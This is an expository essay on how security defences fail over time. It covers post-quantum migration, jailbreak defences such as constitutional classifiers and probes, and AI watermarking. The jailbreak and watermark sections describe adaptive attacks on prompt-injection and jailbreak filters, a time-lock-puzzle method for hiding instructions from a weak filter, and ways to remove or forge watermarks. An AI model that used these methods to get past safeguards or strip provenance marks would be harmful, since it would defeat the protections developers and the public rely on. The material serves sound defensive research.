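Signatures used for logging in do not have this problem, because a server checks the user's identity at the moment of connection. An attacker who learns to forge the signature ten years later cannot use it on past logins. Most such systems can safely keep an old scheme until shortly before it breaks, provided they can switch in time. A device that cannot update its signature-checking code is an exception, because a future attacker could sign malicious software that the device would accept.

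### Mosca's inequality

The mathematician Michele Mosca turned this reasoning into a simple test. Let *x* be the number of years that data must stay secret, *y* the number of years needed to migrate, and *z* the number of years until somebody can break the scheme. Protection fails if

*x* + *y* > *z*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital starts a six-year migration at the end of 2026. Each patient record must stay confidential for ten years after the hospital sends it, and a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption arrives 12 years after the migration starts. Then *x* + *y* is 10 + 6 = 16 years, which exceeds the 12 years of *z* by four.

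Those four years correspond to the records that the hospital sends under the old scheme from 2029 through 2032. The hospital finishes migrating at the end of 2032, and a record sent just before then must stay secret until the end of 2042. The quantum computer arrives at the end of 2038. Records sent before 2029 are no longer sensitive by then, but an attacker who copied the later ones can read them while they are still confidential. To avoid this, the hospital would have to finish migrating in two years or have started four years earlier.

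The hard part is estimating *z*. Vought (2026) told agencies in *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, the instructions for carrying out the executive order, that a suitable quantum computer might arrive in the coming decade. Coker reports warnings from Microsoft and others that one could arrive within five years. In that case, the hospital would still be using the old scheme when it broke, and even data that had to stay secret for only a day would be at risk.

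An organisation can use a probability instead of a single date. On the corrected survival curve, a scheme that has lasted ten years has a 24% chance of breaking in the next ten. At that rate, the chance of a break within the hospital's 16 years would be 1 − 0.76^1.6, or 36%. Cutting the migration from six years to two would lower it only to 28%, because the ten years of secrecy account for most of the exposure. These figures come from past breaks by ordinary computers and exclude the risk from quantum ones.

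For the same reason, *z* should be the time until the first break of any kind. Officials planned the federal timetable around quantum computers, but the weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in December 2026 is reportedly in elliptic curves and may not need a quantum computer. An organisation that set its deadline by the expected arrival of quantum computers may have less time than it planned for.

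### Agility and downgrade attacks

Cryptographic agility addresses the problem by reducing *y*. Vought defines it as building systems so that an organisation can switch algorithms with minimal disruption. For example, programmers can specify the algorithm in a configuration file, which an administrator can edit without waiting for a new version of the software. They can also use libraries that accept new algorithms as add-ons, and key-storage hardware that handles several types of key. Communication protocols can let the two sides negotiate which algorithm to use. In TLS, the browser sends a list of the algorithms it supports and the server picks one.

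Negotiation makes it easy to add a new scheme and tempting to keep the old ones for compatibility. In a downgrade attack, an attacker who controls the connection tricks both sides into using the weakest scheme they both support. In the 1990s, US export rules required software sold abroad to use weak keys, including RSA keys of at most 512 bits. The government relaxed the rules around 2000, but many servers still supported the weak keys 15 years later.

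Two attacks disclosed in 2015 exploited this. In FREAK, the attacker altered the browser's opening message so that it asked for a weak RSA key. The server sent one, and a bug in several browsers made them accept the unrequested key. The attacker could then factor it in hours on rented computers. Logjam did much the same to another method of key exchange, but it relied on a flaw in the protocol instead of a browser bug. The server's signature did not cover the choice of algorithm, so the browser could not tell that the attacker had changed it.

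The current version, TLS 1.3, closes that gap by having the server sign the whole negotiation, and it leaves out many older algorithms. Federal agencies must support it by 2 January 2030. Vought also tells them to make sure they can restrict devices to acceptable algorithms. An agile system therefore needs someone to remove old schemes as well as add new ones, and for SHA-1 the removal was the slow step.

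### Hybrid schemes

A hybrid uses an old scheme and a new one together. A browser and a server agree on a key by carrying out two exchanges, such as one with an elliptic curve and one with ML-KEM. They feed both secrets into a function that produces the final key, so an attacker has to break both exchanges to recover it. A hybrid signature is two signatures on the same document, and the recipient accepts it only if both are valid.

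The collapse of SIKE shows the value of combining a new scheme with an older one. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real web traffic, but only alongside an elliptic curve. When Castryck and Decru broke SIKE three years later, the curve still protected any traffic recorded during the test. After the reports about elliptic curves, ML-KEM may also be needed to keep connections secret if the curve fails.

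If each component of a hybrid had a 24% chance of breaking within ten years and the breaks were independent, the chance of both breaking would be about 6%. Independence is more plausible here than it was for MD5 and SHA-1 because the two components rely on different mathematics. But a quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve component, leaving the hybrid only as strong as the newer component.

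Hybrids need more computation and send more data. The signatures are the bulkiest part. The smallest ML-DSA signature in the standard is 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve signature, and a hybrid has to carry both. Vought's estimate of roughly one to two kilobytes for ML-DSA is too low. The extra code also creates more places for mistakes. Vought calls the approach an "intricate and resource-intensive stopgap" and leaves the choice to each agency. NIST has confirmed that it will validate modules that use hybrid key exchange.

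Moody and colleagues expect most hybrids to be temporary. An organisation that adopts one will have to migrate a second time to drop the old scheme, dealing with the same devices, stored data and purchasing cycles.

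## Jailbreak defences

AI developers can replace a jailbreak defence in weeks, while SHA-1's withdrawal will have taken decades, but jailbreak defences also fail much sooner. The closest precedent for these failures comes from image recognition. In 2013 researchers found they could make a classifier give almost any wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, gives the example of a system that was 88% sure a picture showed a tabby cat and 99% sure an altered copy showed guacamole. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples.

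Attackers can automatically find changes to a picture that cause a model to make errors. Training adjusts a model's parameters, a little at a time, in whatever direction reduces its errors. An attacker uses the same procedure to adjust the picture's pixels in whatever direction increases them.

Many published defences stopped the attacks their designers tried but failed against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker knows the defence and adjusts to it. In February 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences that a leading machine-learning conference had just accepted. They broke six completely and one partly, about three months before the conference. Those seven mostly hid the direction in which an attacker should adjust the pixels but did not remove the weakness. In 2020 Florian Tramèr, Carlini and two others got past 13 more defences, even though the designers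 had tried to test them against adaptive attacks.

Carlini later broke a defence from a top security conference by changing one character of its test code. The classifier's accuracy was 92% on ordinary pictures and 5% under his attack. The accuracy of the best defences on a standard set of images rose steadily until 2020 and then levelled off, although the earlier trend would have taken it to about 90% by 2024. Carlini concludes that, after some 9,000 papers in ten years, the field has made very limited progress on a problem that any five-year-old can solve.

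He expects defences for language models to be harder to assess. He can find out in two days whether an image defence works, but he doubts that anyone can do this for a language model. No formula measures whether an answer explains how to build a bomb, and an attacker cannot adjust words as smoothly as pixels. He concedes that text may be easier to defend, since it offers far fewer possible inputs. He advises avoiding any goal that requires solving adversarial examples first. Image researchers assumed that the attacker had complete access to the model, but a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withhold that access.

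### The layers of a defence

An AI company can combine several defences against jailbreaks. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, read the user's message, the model's answer or both, and stop the exchange if it looks harmful. The company can also review usage afterwards, ban accounts and restrict access to its most capable models.

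Activation probes monitor a model's activations, the thousands of internal numbers it computes for each token (a word or part of one). A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Since the model has already computed the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) average the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens during training, so that one odd token does not cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

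A user who gets past one safeguard may still face another. Soon after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a researcher claimed to have jailbroken it. Anthropic replied, according to SecurityWeek, that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the separate classifiers. When those classifiers detect a cybersecurity request, a weaker model answers it.

The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most harmful requests in a field such as biological weapons. Someone attempting a complicated crime would need many answers, so a trick that works for only one question is much less useful.

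### Fixed and adaptive attacks on language models

Designers of language-model defences often repeat the mistake from image recognition of testing against a fixed list of old attacks, in this case prompts. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences from 2024 and 2025, using whichever method seemed most likely to work against each. The paper appeared in October 2025, when the newest defence was about three months old.

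The team used four kinds of attack. Gradient attacks, like those on images, use the model's internals to work out how to change a prompt, but they are still unreliable on text. In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes prompts and learns from how well each one does. In a search attack, a language model repeatedly proposes variations on the most successful prompts so far. The fourth was an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

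| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for the first two, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
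| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

Fixed attacks had succeeded far less often, as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. For most of the 12 defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero. MELON relies on the attacker not knowing a hidden prompt, but the search attack succeeded against it 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence. On a subset of the scenarios, human contestants collectively succeeded every time, compared with 69% for the search attack.

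The rates come from different tests, so they cannot be used to rank the defences. Most of the tests involved prompt injection by outsiders, and only RPO and Circuit Breakers were tested against jailbreaks by the user. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure the resources each break required. They show that the defences can be broken, but not whether an ordinary criminal would have the resources to do it.

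Two papers from November 2026 found the same gap. One of them, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), tested AI agents that use websites on a person's behalf. Attackers who knew the defence and had up to ten rounds to adjust their attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average across 21 configurations.

Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji (2026), in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack*, measured how often attacks succeed when the attacker can retry. On one small model, their best defence let through 9.7% of attacks from a fixed list. With ten attempts at each request, an attacker running on an ordinary graphics card succeeded on 45.0%. Ten independent attempts with a 9.7% chance each would have succeeded 64% of the time, so some requests must resist repeated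 attempts better than others. In a smaller test, the attacker did almost as well without seeing the model's replies. The defence also raised the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model refused from 9.6% to 19.6%.

### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers have held up much better. The company writes a "constitution" of rules about what the model may discuss. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most dangerous chemicals. The company then generates artificial conversations from the constitution and trains classifiers on them. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version, introduced in early 2025, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%.

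People trying to earn a bounty test a safeguard harder than a list of prompts does. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to make a guarded model answer ten forbidden questions with a single method, and that none succeeded. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, later reported that human testers had found one fully successful attack in over 3,700 hours.

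Further testing exposed a flaw in the design, which used one classifier to read only the question and another to read only the answer. An attacker could make each text look harmless by itself. Cunningham and colleagues counted 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against a system of this type. Four were universal, which in this test meant that they got the model to answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model. Those four took an average of 27 hours to find.

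Like an average lifetime calculated only from broken ciphers, that figure is too low, because it leaves out the hours of everyone who failed.

The replacement, called an exchange classifier, reads the answer together with the question. Testers found two serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts. One was universal and took 100 hours to find. The rate per attempt was less than half the old system's, but with so few vulnerabilities, a gap at least this large in the new system's favour would appear by chance about a quarter of the time even if the two were equally weak.

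A jailbreak can also make the model less useful to the attacker. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% normally, but 32.3% and 49% under two of the attacks. Attackers may be able to reduce this loss of accuracy, since it varied so much between the two attacks.

The exchange classifier used about 50% more computing power than the system it replaced, so Anthropic built a more efficient two-stage version. A probe screens all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines the probe with a stronger classifier. This system needs less than a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computing power and flags 0.05% of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first generation. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours on it without finding a universal jailbreak.

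The 1,700 hours of testing without a universal jailbreak are a censored observation, measured in hours instead of years. If testers found universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of about one every 570 hours, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none in 1,700 hours. The result also depends on who is testing. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in an earlier two-stage version without probes, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

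Automation has since weakened the claim that only skilled people can break these systems. In February 2026 AISI announced what it believes is the first automated attack to defeat constitutional classifiers. The attack also defeated the input classifier for OpenAI's GPT-5 without starting from a human-written attack. AISI warned that this method will be hard to stop by examining one conversation at a time, and advised developers to look for suspicious patterns across many. Bans and usage reviews may therefore matter more as attacks become easier to automate.

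### Expert hours per jailbreak

AISI's staff also measure how long they take to break a system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading models, released six months apart, on requests related to biological misuse. Staff broke the earlier model in ten minutes because a publicly known attack worked. The later model took them over seven hours and required a new attack, which is roughly a fortyfold increase in effort, or a little over five bits in cryptographic terms. By the time of the report, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

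The improvement was very uneven. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI team member Davies (2025) describes a model that took about five hours to break on biological requests but ten minutes on other harmful ones. The time needed to break the latest models ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours across companies. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

More capable models are not reliably safer. Among models in a public contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. Davies attributes the large gains in resistance to companies' spending on classifiers and additional training, and finds that attackers become more sophisticated each time defenders make progress.

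The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AISI needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version.

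Claude Fable 5's safeguards did better. Anthropic said in June 2026 that testers had spent thousands of hours testing them without finding a universal jailbreak. AISI was among the testers, so its run of successes had stopped, at least for a while.

| System | Type of harm | Effort to find a universal jailbreak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier of two leading models | Biological | 10 minutes | AISI |
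| Model released six months later | Biological | Over 7 hours | AISI |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | The Decoder |
| First-generation constitutional classifiers, retested | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 27 hours on average for the four found | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Exchange classifier | Same | 100 hours for the one found | Cunningham and colleagues |
| Two-stage system with probes | Same | None found in over 1,700 hours | Cunningham and colleagues |
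| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Mainly cyber | None found in thousands of hours | Anthropic |

AISI's staff are specialists, whereas bounty hunters vary in skill, so the hours in different rows are not directly comparable. The figures are evidence that the best-defended systems now take more effort to attack on a few subjects, but the figures cannot safely be extrapolated.

Later announcements use other measures. Anthropic reports no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak, because critical is the highest level on the company's scale. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than its predecessor to requests from human testers, but this comparison does not measure how long a determined attacker would need to jailbreak the model.

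Old jailbreaks seem to be getting less effective. In *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, Hall (2026) counted how many jailbreaks already known to the security firm 0DIN still worked on three successive Claude models, and the number fell from 130 to 91 to 11. But results on a fixed set of known jailbreaks are little evidence of how well the models resist new ones.

### The limits of a weak filter

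Cryptographers have given a theoretical reason to expect gaps in filters. A filter is practical because it is smaller and faster than the model it guards. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proved that this difference in computing power can make harmful prompts impossible for the filter to recognise.

The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. In the original version, the solver squares a number *t* times, each time keeping only the remainder after division by *N*, the product of two large primes. Each squaring needs the result of the previous one, so adding computers does not speed up the work. The puzzle's maker knows the primes and can use them to solve it faster.

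Suppose an attacker locks a harmful instruction in a puzzle that looks like a random number. Ordinary prompts also contain randomness, since people can word requests in many ways. The attacker generates an innocent-looking prompt, using the puzzle in place of the random choices of wording. A model with enough time can recover the puzzle, solve it and follow the instruction. A much faster filter cannot distinguish this prompt from a harmless one. If it could, it could also tell the puzzle from a random number without doing the work of solving it, which contradicts the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

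The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, that there are many possible harmless prompts, and that the filter is much weaker than the model and has no access to the model's internals. Under these assumptions, there is a model for which every such filter fails. The model in the proof is built to find the puzzle and obey it, and commercial models may not behave this way, so the title of Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes further than the theorem. The result matters most to a regulator who wants one external filter to work on every company's model.

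In small experiments, Ball and colleagues found that the Llama Guard filter let through 34% of a set of jailbreak prompts, and up to 88% when they disguised the same prompts. This confirms that attackers can exploit a weak filter in practice, but it does not test the theorem.

A second theorem sets a different limit on filters that check answers. The limit holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model, but it applies where harm is hard to recognise, as in a business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. If anyone can easily see that an answer is harmful, a filter for it is trivial to build. Weapon instructions may often be closer to that case, if the model gives them in plain language.

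The theorems leave several defences possible. A company can use as much computing power to check prompts as to answer them, or it can look inside the model. Anthropic's probes do the latter with little extra computation, because they reuse what the model has already computed. The proof also considers prompts one at a time, whereas a company can ban a user after repeated suspicious attempts. Missing an attack at the first stage remains a serious problem, however. Bayoumi and colleagues first tried a design that defended only the prompts a classifier flagged as risky. The classifier failed to flag 116 of 300 harmful prompts, and those accounted for 73% of successful attacks.

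### Patches and the cost of an attack

A company can repair a filter quickly because it doesn't have to retrain the main model. For example, Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past the model's safeguards, and Anthropic took it offline. On 30 June, 18 days after the controls began, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Those 18 days included reviews with the government, so the technical work may have taken less time. The fix also increased the number of harmless coding requests blocked.

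Whether the Amazon technique counted as a break is debatable. Anthropic found that less capable models could identify the same software flaws and called the jailbreak minor. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the government's report, saw only "the model working as intended" for defenders (quoted in Willison 2026). On the scale of failure used for cryptography, the technique resembles a first weakness. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak was closer to a practical break, because it worked on every request in the test and took less than a working day to develop.

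Serious testing produces a practical break in a jailbreak defence within hours to months, and developers can patch it within weeks or perhaps days. A patch usually blocks one technique, so attackers look for another. Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that other people have already downloaded.

Calling a defence "broken" conveys little, since the word applies equally to a model that was jailbroken in ten minutes and one that took 100 hours. The two differ in the effort an attack requires, which can keep rising even if every version eventually fails. Any estimate of that effort should state the date, the type of harm and the attacker's skills and tools. It should also separate the effort of finding a jailbreak from the effort of reusing one. The ten-minute jailbreak was so quick because someone else had already published an attack.

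The damage an attack makes possible matters as well. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed a draft scale for jailbreak severity with five levels, each several times more serious than the one below. A jailbreak's score depends on how far it takes attackers beyond what their existing tools can do, how many tasks it works on, how easily they can use it and how easily they can find it. The draft gives the example of a jailbreak that makes a model reveal Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it.

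## Watermarks on AI-generated content

A company can patch a jailbreak filter because every request passes through its own computers, but it loses control of a watermark once the text or image leaves them. People can then edit the content however they like, and a better watermark introduced next year won't protect content generated this year.

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. Often several tokens would do equally well, and a watermark exploits the freedom to choose among them.

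John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published the best-known simple watermarking scheme in January 2023. Before choosing each token, the software combines the preceding token with a secret key and uses the result to sort the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The split looks random and changes with the preceding token. The software then adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token. If "grey" and "overcast" are equally likely and only "grey" is green, a δ of 2 makes the odds e^2 to 1, or about 7 to 1, in favour of "grey".

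The bonus for green tokens makes little difference when only one token fits. A red token with a 99.9% chance still has a chance of about 99% after every other token gets the bonus. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of Newton's *Principia*, after which the next word has to be "Mathematica". Factual passages, computer code and lightly proofread text therefore carry a weaker mark.

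The detector needs the text and the key, but not the model. It rebuilds the two lists for each position and counts the green tokens. If the green list holds a fraction γ of the vocabulary, about that fraction of the tokens in unmarked text will be green. When *g* of *T* tokens are green, the detector calculates

*z* = (*g* − γ*T*) / √(*T*γ(1 − γ))

The *z*-score is the number of standard deviations by which the number of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. With γ = 0.5, a human text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green tokens. If 130 are green, *z* = 30/√50 = 4.24, and about one human text in 90,000 would score that high by chance. A 40-token passage with the same share has 26 green tokens and a *z* of 1.90, and about one human text in 35 would score that high by chance.

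Editing weakens the signal in the same way. If someone rewords the 200-token text so that half the positions are green only by chance, the expected count falls to 115 and *z* to 2.12. A teacher who treated that score as proof would accuse about one honest student in 60.

Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text replaces the bonus with a tournament. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate a 0 or a 1 for each round. In each round, it pairs the candidates, keeps the one with the higher value, and breaks ties at random. Averaged over all possible keys, each token is as likely to win as it would be without the watermark, but the winners have more 1s than expected by chance. The detector compares these values with the patterns expected from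 marked and unmarked text (Google DeepMind, 2024). When Google DeepMind gave marked answers to some users of its Gemini chatbot, it found no statistically significant change in their ratings.

### Image watermarks and signed metadata

Images have more room for a hidden pattern than text does. Changing a pixel's green value from 196 to 197 makes no visible difference, so software can store a mark in the last bit of each value. The mark disappears if somebody resizes the picture or, as EFF points out, randomizes those bits. Newer methods train a neural network to add a mark that survives such changes. *On-Device Watermarking* (Kherraz, 2025) describes one called Stable Signature, which trains a second network to read the mark from altered copies. Google's SynthID also covers images, music and video.

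Signed metadata is information attached to an image file rather than hidden in the picture. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that creates an image computes its hash, adds a statement such as the name of the AI model, and signs both with a private key. Anyone can then check that neither the image nor the statement has changed. A forger would have to steal a trusted key, obtain one dishonestly or break the signature scheme, so the record of broken cryptography applies directly.

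Removing the note takes no skill. A screenshot leaves it behind, and many websites strip metadata from the pictures people upload. Fritz (2026), in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content*, a study for the European Commission, also points out that the signature confirms only who made the statement, not whether it is true. Fritz criticises C2PA for accepting signatures made with expired or revoked certificates, which browser makers no longer allow on the web.

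### Removal

The easiest way to remove a text watermark is to ask another model to reword the text. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, tried this with an open version of SynthID-Text on a small Google model. The detector recognised four of five original texts but none of the ten versions that GPT-4o had paraphrased or summarised. The originals scored 0.520 on average and the rewritten versions 0.503, against about 0.5 for chance. The detection threshold was 0.52, so the average original only just reached it. The test is therefore better evidence that the watermark was faint to begin with than of how well Google's own system withstands rewording.

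*Google's LLM Watermarking System is Vulnerable to Layer Inflation Attack*, by Omidi, Dong and Wang, shows a more basic weakness by proving that a detector that simply averages the tournament values becomes vulnerable as the number of rounds grows. The paper reports that an attack exploiting this weakness breaks SynthID-Text completely, without access to the model's internals.

Anthropic concedes that a complete rewrite removes Claude's mark and adds that the result may no longer count as AI-generated. That defence works if a person does the rewriting, but not if a second model does, because then no human has written any of the text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* also warns that, even without editing, six older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how random the word choice is.

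Image watermarks have done little better. In 2025 Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner presented UnMarker, a program that removes watermarks without access to the key or the detector. Even the most durable watermark they tested could be detected in only 43% of the altered images. The winners of a removal contest at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, removed 95.7% of the watermarks with little damage to the images.

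### Forgery

A politician could forge a watermark on an embarrassing photograph and then dismiss the picture as a fake. Kherraz considers forgery worse for public trust than removing a watermark, because people could no longer believe even a positive result.

Green-list schemes are open to forgery because the marked text reveals the lists. An attacker can ask the model for many answers and note which word sequences appear more often than in ordinary writing. Nikola Jovanović and colleagues at ETH Zurich showed in 2024 that an attacker could do this for less than $50 and then forge or remove marks with an average success rate of over 80%.

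In April 2026 a software developer claimed to have reverse-engineered Google's SynthID watermark for images, and to be able to remove it or add it to other pictures. Google said the claim was untrue. Weatherbed's verdict in *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* was "Kind of, but not really". A forecaster should record this as a disputed claim, not as a practical break dated April 2026. Anyone could confirm the SHA-1 collision by hashing the two files, but outsiders cannot test a SynthID forgery as conclusively without Google's detector.

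The same secrecy can hide a real break. Gleichauf and Geer (2024), in *Digital Watermarks Are Not Ready for Large Language Models*, apply to watermarks the computer security rule that a defence should never fail silently. Text stripped of its watermark looks like ordinary text, and marks made with a stolen key are identical to real ones. A company can replace a stolen key, but it cannot re-mark documents already in circulation, so every mark made with the old key becomes doubtful.

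### Models that add no mark

Even a perfectly secure watermark can fail to identify most AI-generated content, because many models don't add one. The software that picks a model's words also applies the SynthID-Text watermark, and anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can leave the watermark out. Users could turn off the watermark in the first public version of the image generator Stable Diffusion by disabling one line of code. Stable Signature builds the watermark into the model itself to prevent this, but other researchers later removed it with a little extra training.

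EFF adds that governments running disinformation campaigns can build their own models and are unlikely to mark the output. An unmarked model can be weaker than the marked one, because it only needs to be good enough to reword the marked model's text.

Some AI-generated content carries no watermark. This gap exists from the day a watermark is released, so it has no break date, and a survival curve for watermarking schemes would miss it. The size of the gap depends on the share of AI-generated content that carries a mark, which nobody has measured reliably.

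### What the impossibility proof covers

In November 2023 Hanlin Zhang, Boaz Barak and four others published *Watermarks in the Sand*, which proves that, under two assumptions, no watermark can resist every attacker. First, the attacker can tell whether an altered answer is still a good response to the original request. Second, the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve the answer's quality, and enough of these changes in a row can turn one good answer into practically any other.

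Under these assumptions, an attacker can remove the watermark by repeatedly changing a few words, keeping the new version if it is still good and otherwise going back to the previous one. After enough rounds, the text is close to a random pick from all the good answers. Hardly any of those carry the mark, because a detector that found it in a large share of them would constantly flag text that people wrote themselves. The attacker doesn't need to have the key or know which scheme the company used.

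Both assumptions are plausible for essays and pictures, and more so as AI improves, because a model can judge quality and make the changes. They are less plausible when good answers are rare or hard to reach from one another through small changes. A short program, for example, may have only a few correct versions, but that also leaves few choices for encoding a watermark.

The proof doesn't rule out all useful watermarks. It concerns only "strong" watermarks, which nobody can remove without spoiling the content, so a weaker mark can still identify text that people copy unchanged or edit lightly. It also doesn't rule out marks that nobody can forge, and it doesn't affect signed metadata, which was never meant to resist removal. The proof doesn't show that the attack takes little computation, since the number of rounds depends on the content. But a watermark designer has no equivalent of lengthening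 a key to make the attack harder.

### Marks with security proofs

Cryptographers have proved other properties of watermarks. In 2023, Miranda Christ, Sam Gunn and Or Zamir described a text watermark that nobody without the key can distinguish from unmarked text in any feasible amount of computing time. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, so the security of this property can be expressed in bits. The property also rules out forgery that starts by spotting unusual word patterns.

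*Security, Privacy, and Provenance for Generative AI*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, presents the first text watermark that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The model writes a passage, software creates a digital signature of the passage's hash, and the model then chooses its next words to encode that signature. Anyone with the public key can read and verify it. Rewording the signed passage invalidates the signature, so the scheme protects well against forgery but poorly against removal.

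The dissertation also proves that an image watermark could be both publicly checkable and hard to remove, given a suitable model for summarising pictures as lists of numbers. A picture's list must stay nearly the same however an attacker alters the picture without changing what it shows. Nobody can build such a model today, probably for the same reason that defences for image classifiers failed.

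### The record of marks and locks on media

It is too early to estimate how long AI watermarks will last before someone breaks them, but film and music companies have been trying since the 1990s to protect content that is in their customers' possession.

In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI), a group of music and electronics companies, invited the public to remove four watermarks it was considering for recorded music. For each watermark, contestants received one song with and without the mark, and a second song with the mark only. They could use an online checker to see whether they had removed the mark from the second song. The contest lasted about three weeks. Edward Felten of Princeton and his colleagues compared the marked and unmarked copies, worked out what the marks added to the sound, and reported that they had defeated all four.

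DVDs used encryption rather than watermarks. Their Content Scramble System (CSS) had a key of only 40 bits, and every player had to contain a key to play a film. In October 1999, three years after the first players went on sale, hackers who had taken a key from a software player released DeCSS, a program that unlocked the discs.

The makers of the next generation of discs corrected the obvious mistake by using AES with 128-bit keys in their system, AACS. The first discs appeared in spring 2006, and by December a hacker had published a program that unlocked them with keys found in a computer's memory while a film was playing. Kherraz praises AACS because its licensing authority can revoke a stolen key so that it no longer works with new discs. The authority did this in April 2007, but in May hackers published a replacement key about a week before the discs that needed it reached the shops.

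HDCP, which encrypts the signal between a player and a screen, lasted longest. Scott Crosby and four colleagues showed in 2001 that the keys from about 40 devices would be enough to calculate the system's master key. Somebody posted the master key online in September 2010.

| System | Released | Practical break | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDMI watermarks | September 2000, for the contest | October 2000 | About 3 weeks |
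| AACS | Spring 2006 | December 2006 | About 9 months |
| CSS | Late 1996 | October 1999 | About 3 years |
| HDCP | February 2000 | September 2010 | About 10½ years |

The median time to failure for the four watermarks is a little under two years, compared with about 22 years for well-known cryptographic schemes. The watermark figure is too low because the sample includes only famous failures and no survivors, but the gap is large enough that a broader sample would probably not close it.

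An attacker who has watermarked content can alter it until the mark is gone. Copy protection on video discs had a similar weakness. A cipher protects a message from people who do not have the key, but a DVD player has to contain the key, so an attacker who owns a player can extract the key without breaking the cipher. This is why AACS, the copy protection on Blu-ray discs, was no safer than CSS, the earlier system on DVDs, even though AACS used AES, a much stronger cipher.

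An AI company that keeps its watermark key on its own computers avoids the weakness that ruined CSS and AACS. It still has the same problem as SDMI, and in one respect the problem is worse, because SDMI's contestants had only three files to study, while a chatbot's users can request as many marked texts as they like. Companies that release open-weight models are in the same position as the DVD industry, because users have the software that adds the mark.

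### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

Despite this record, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a form that machines can detect. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. Nemecek and colleagues note that the Act sets no numerical threshold for robustness.

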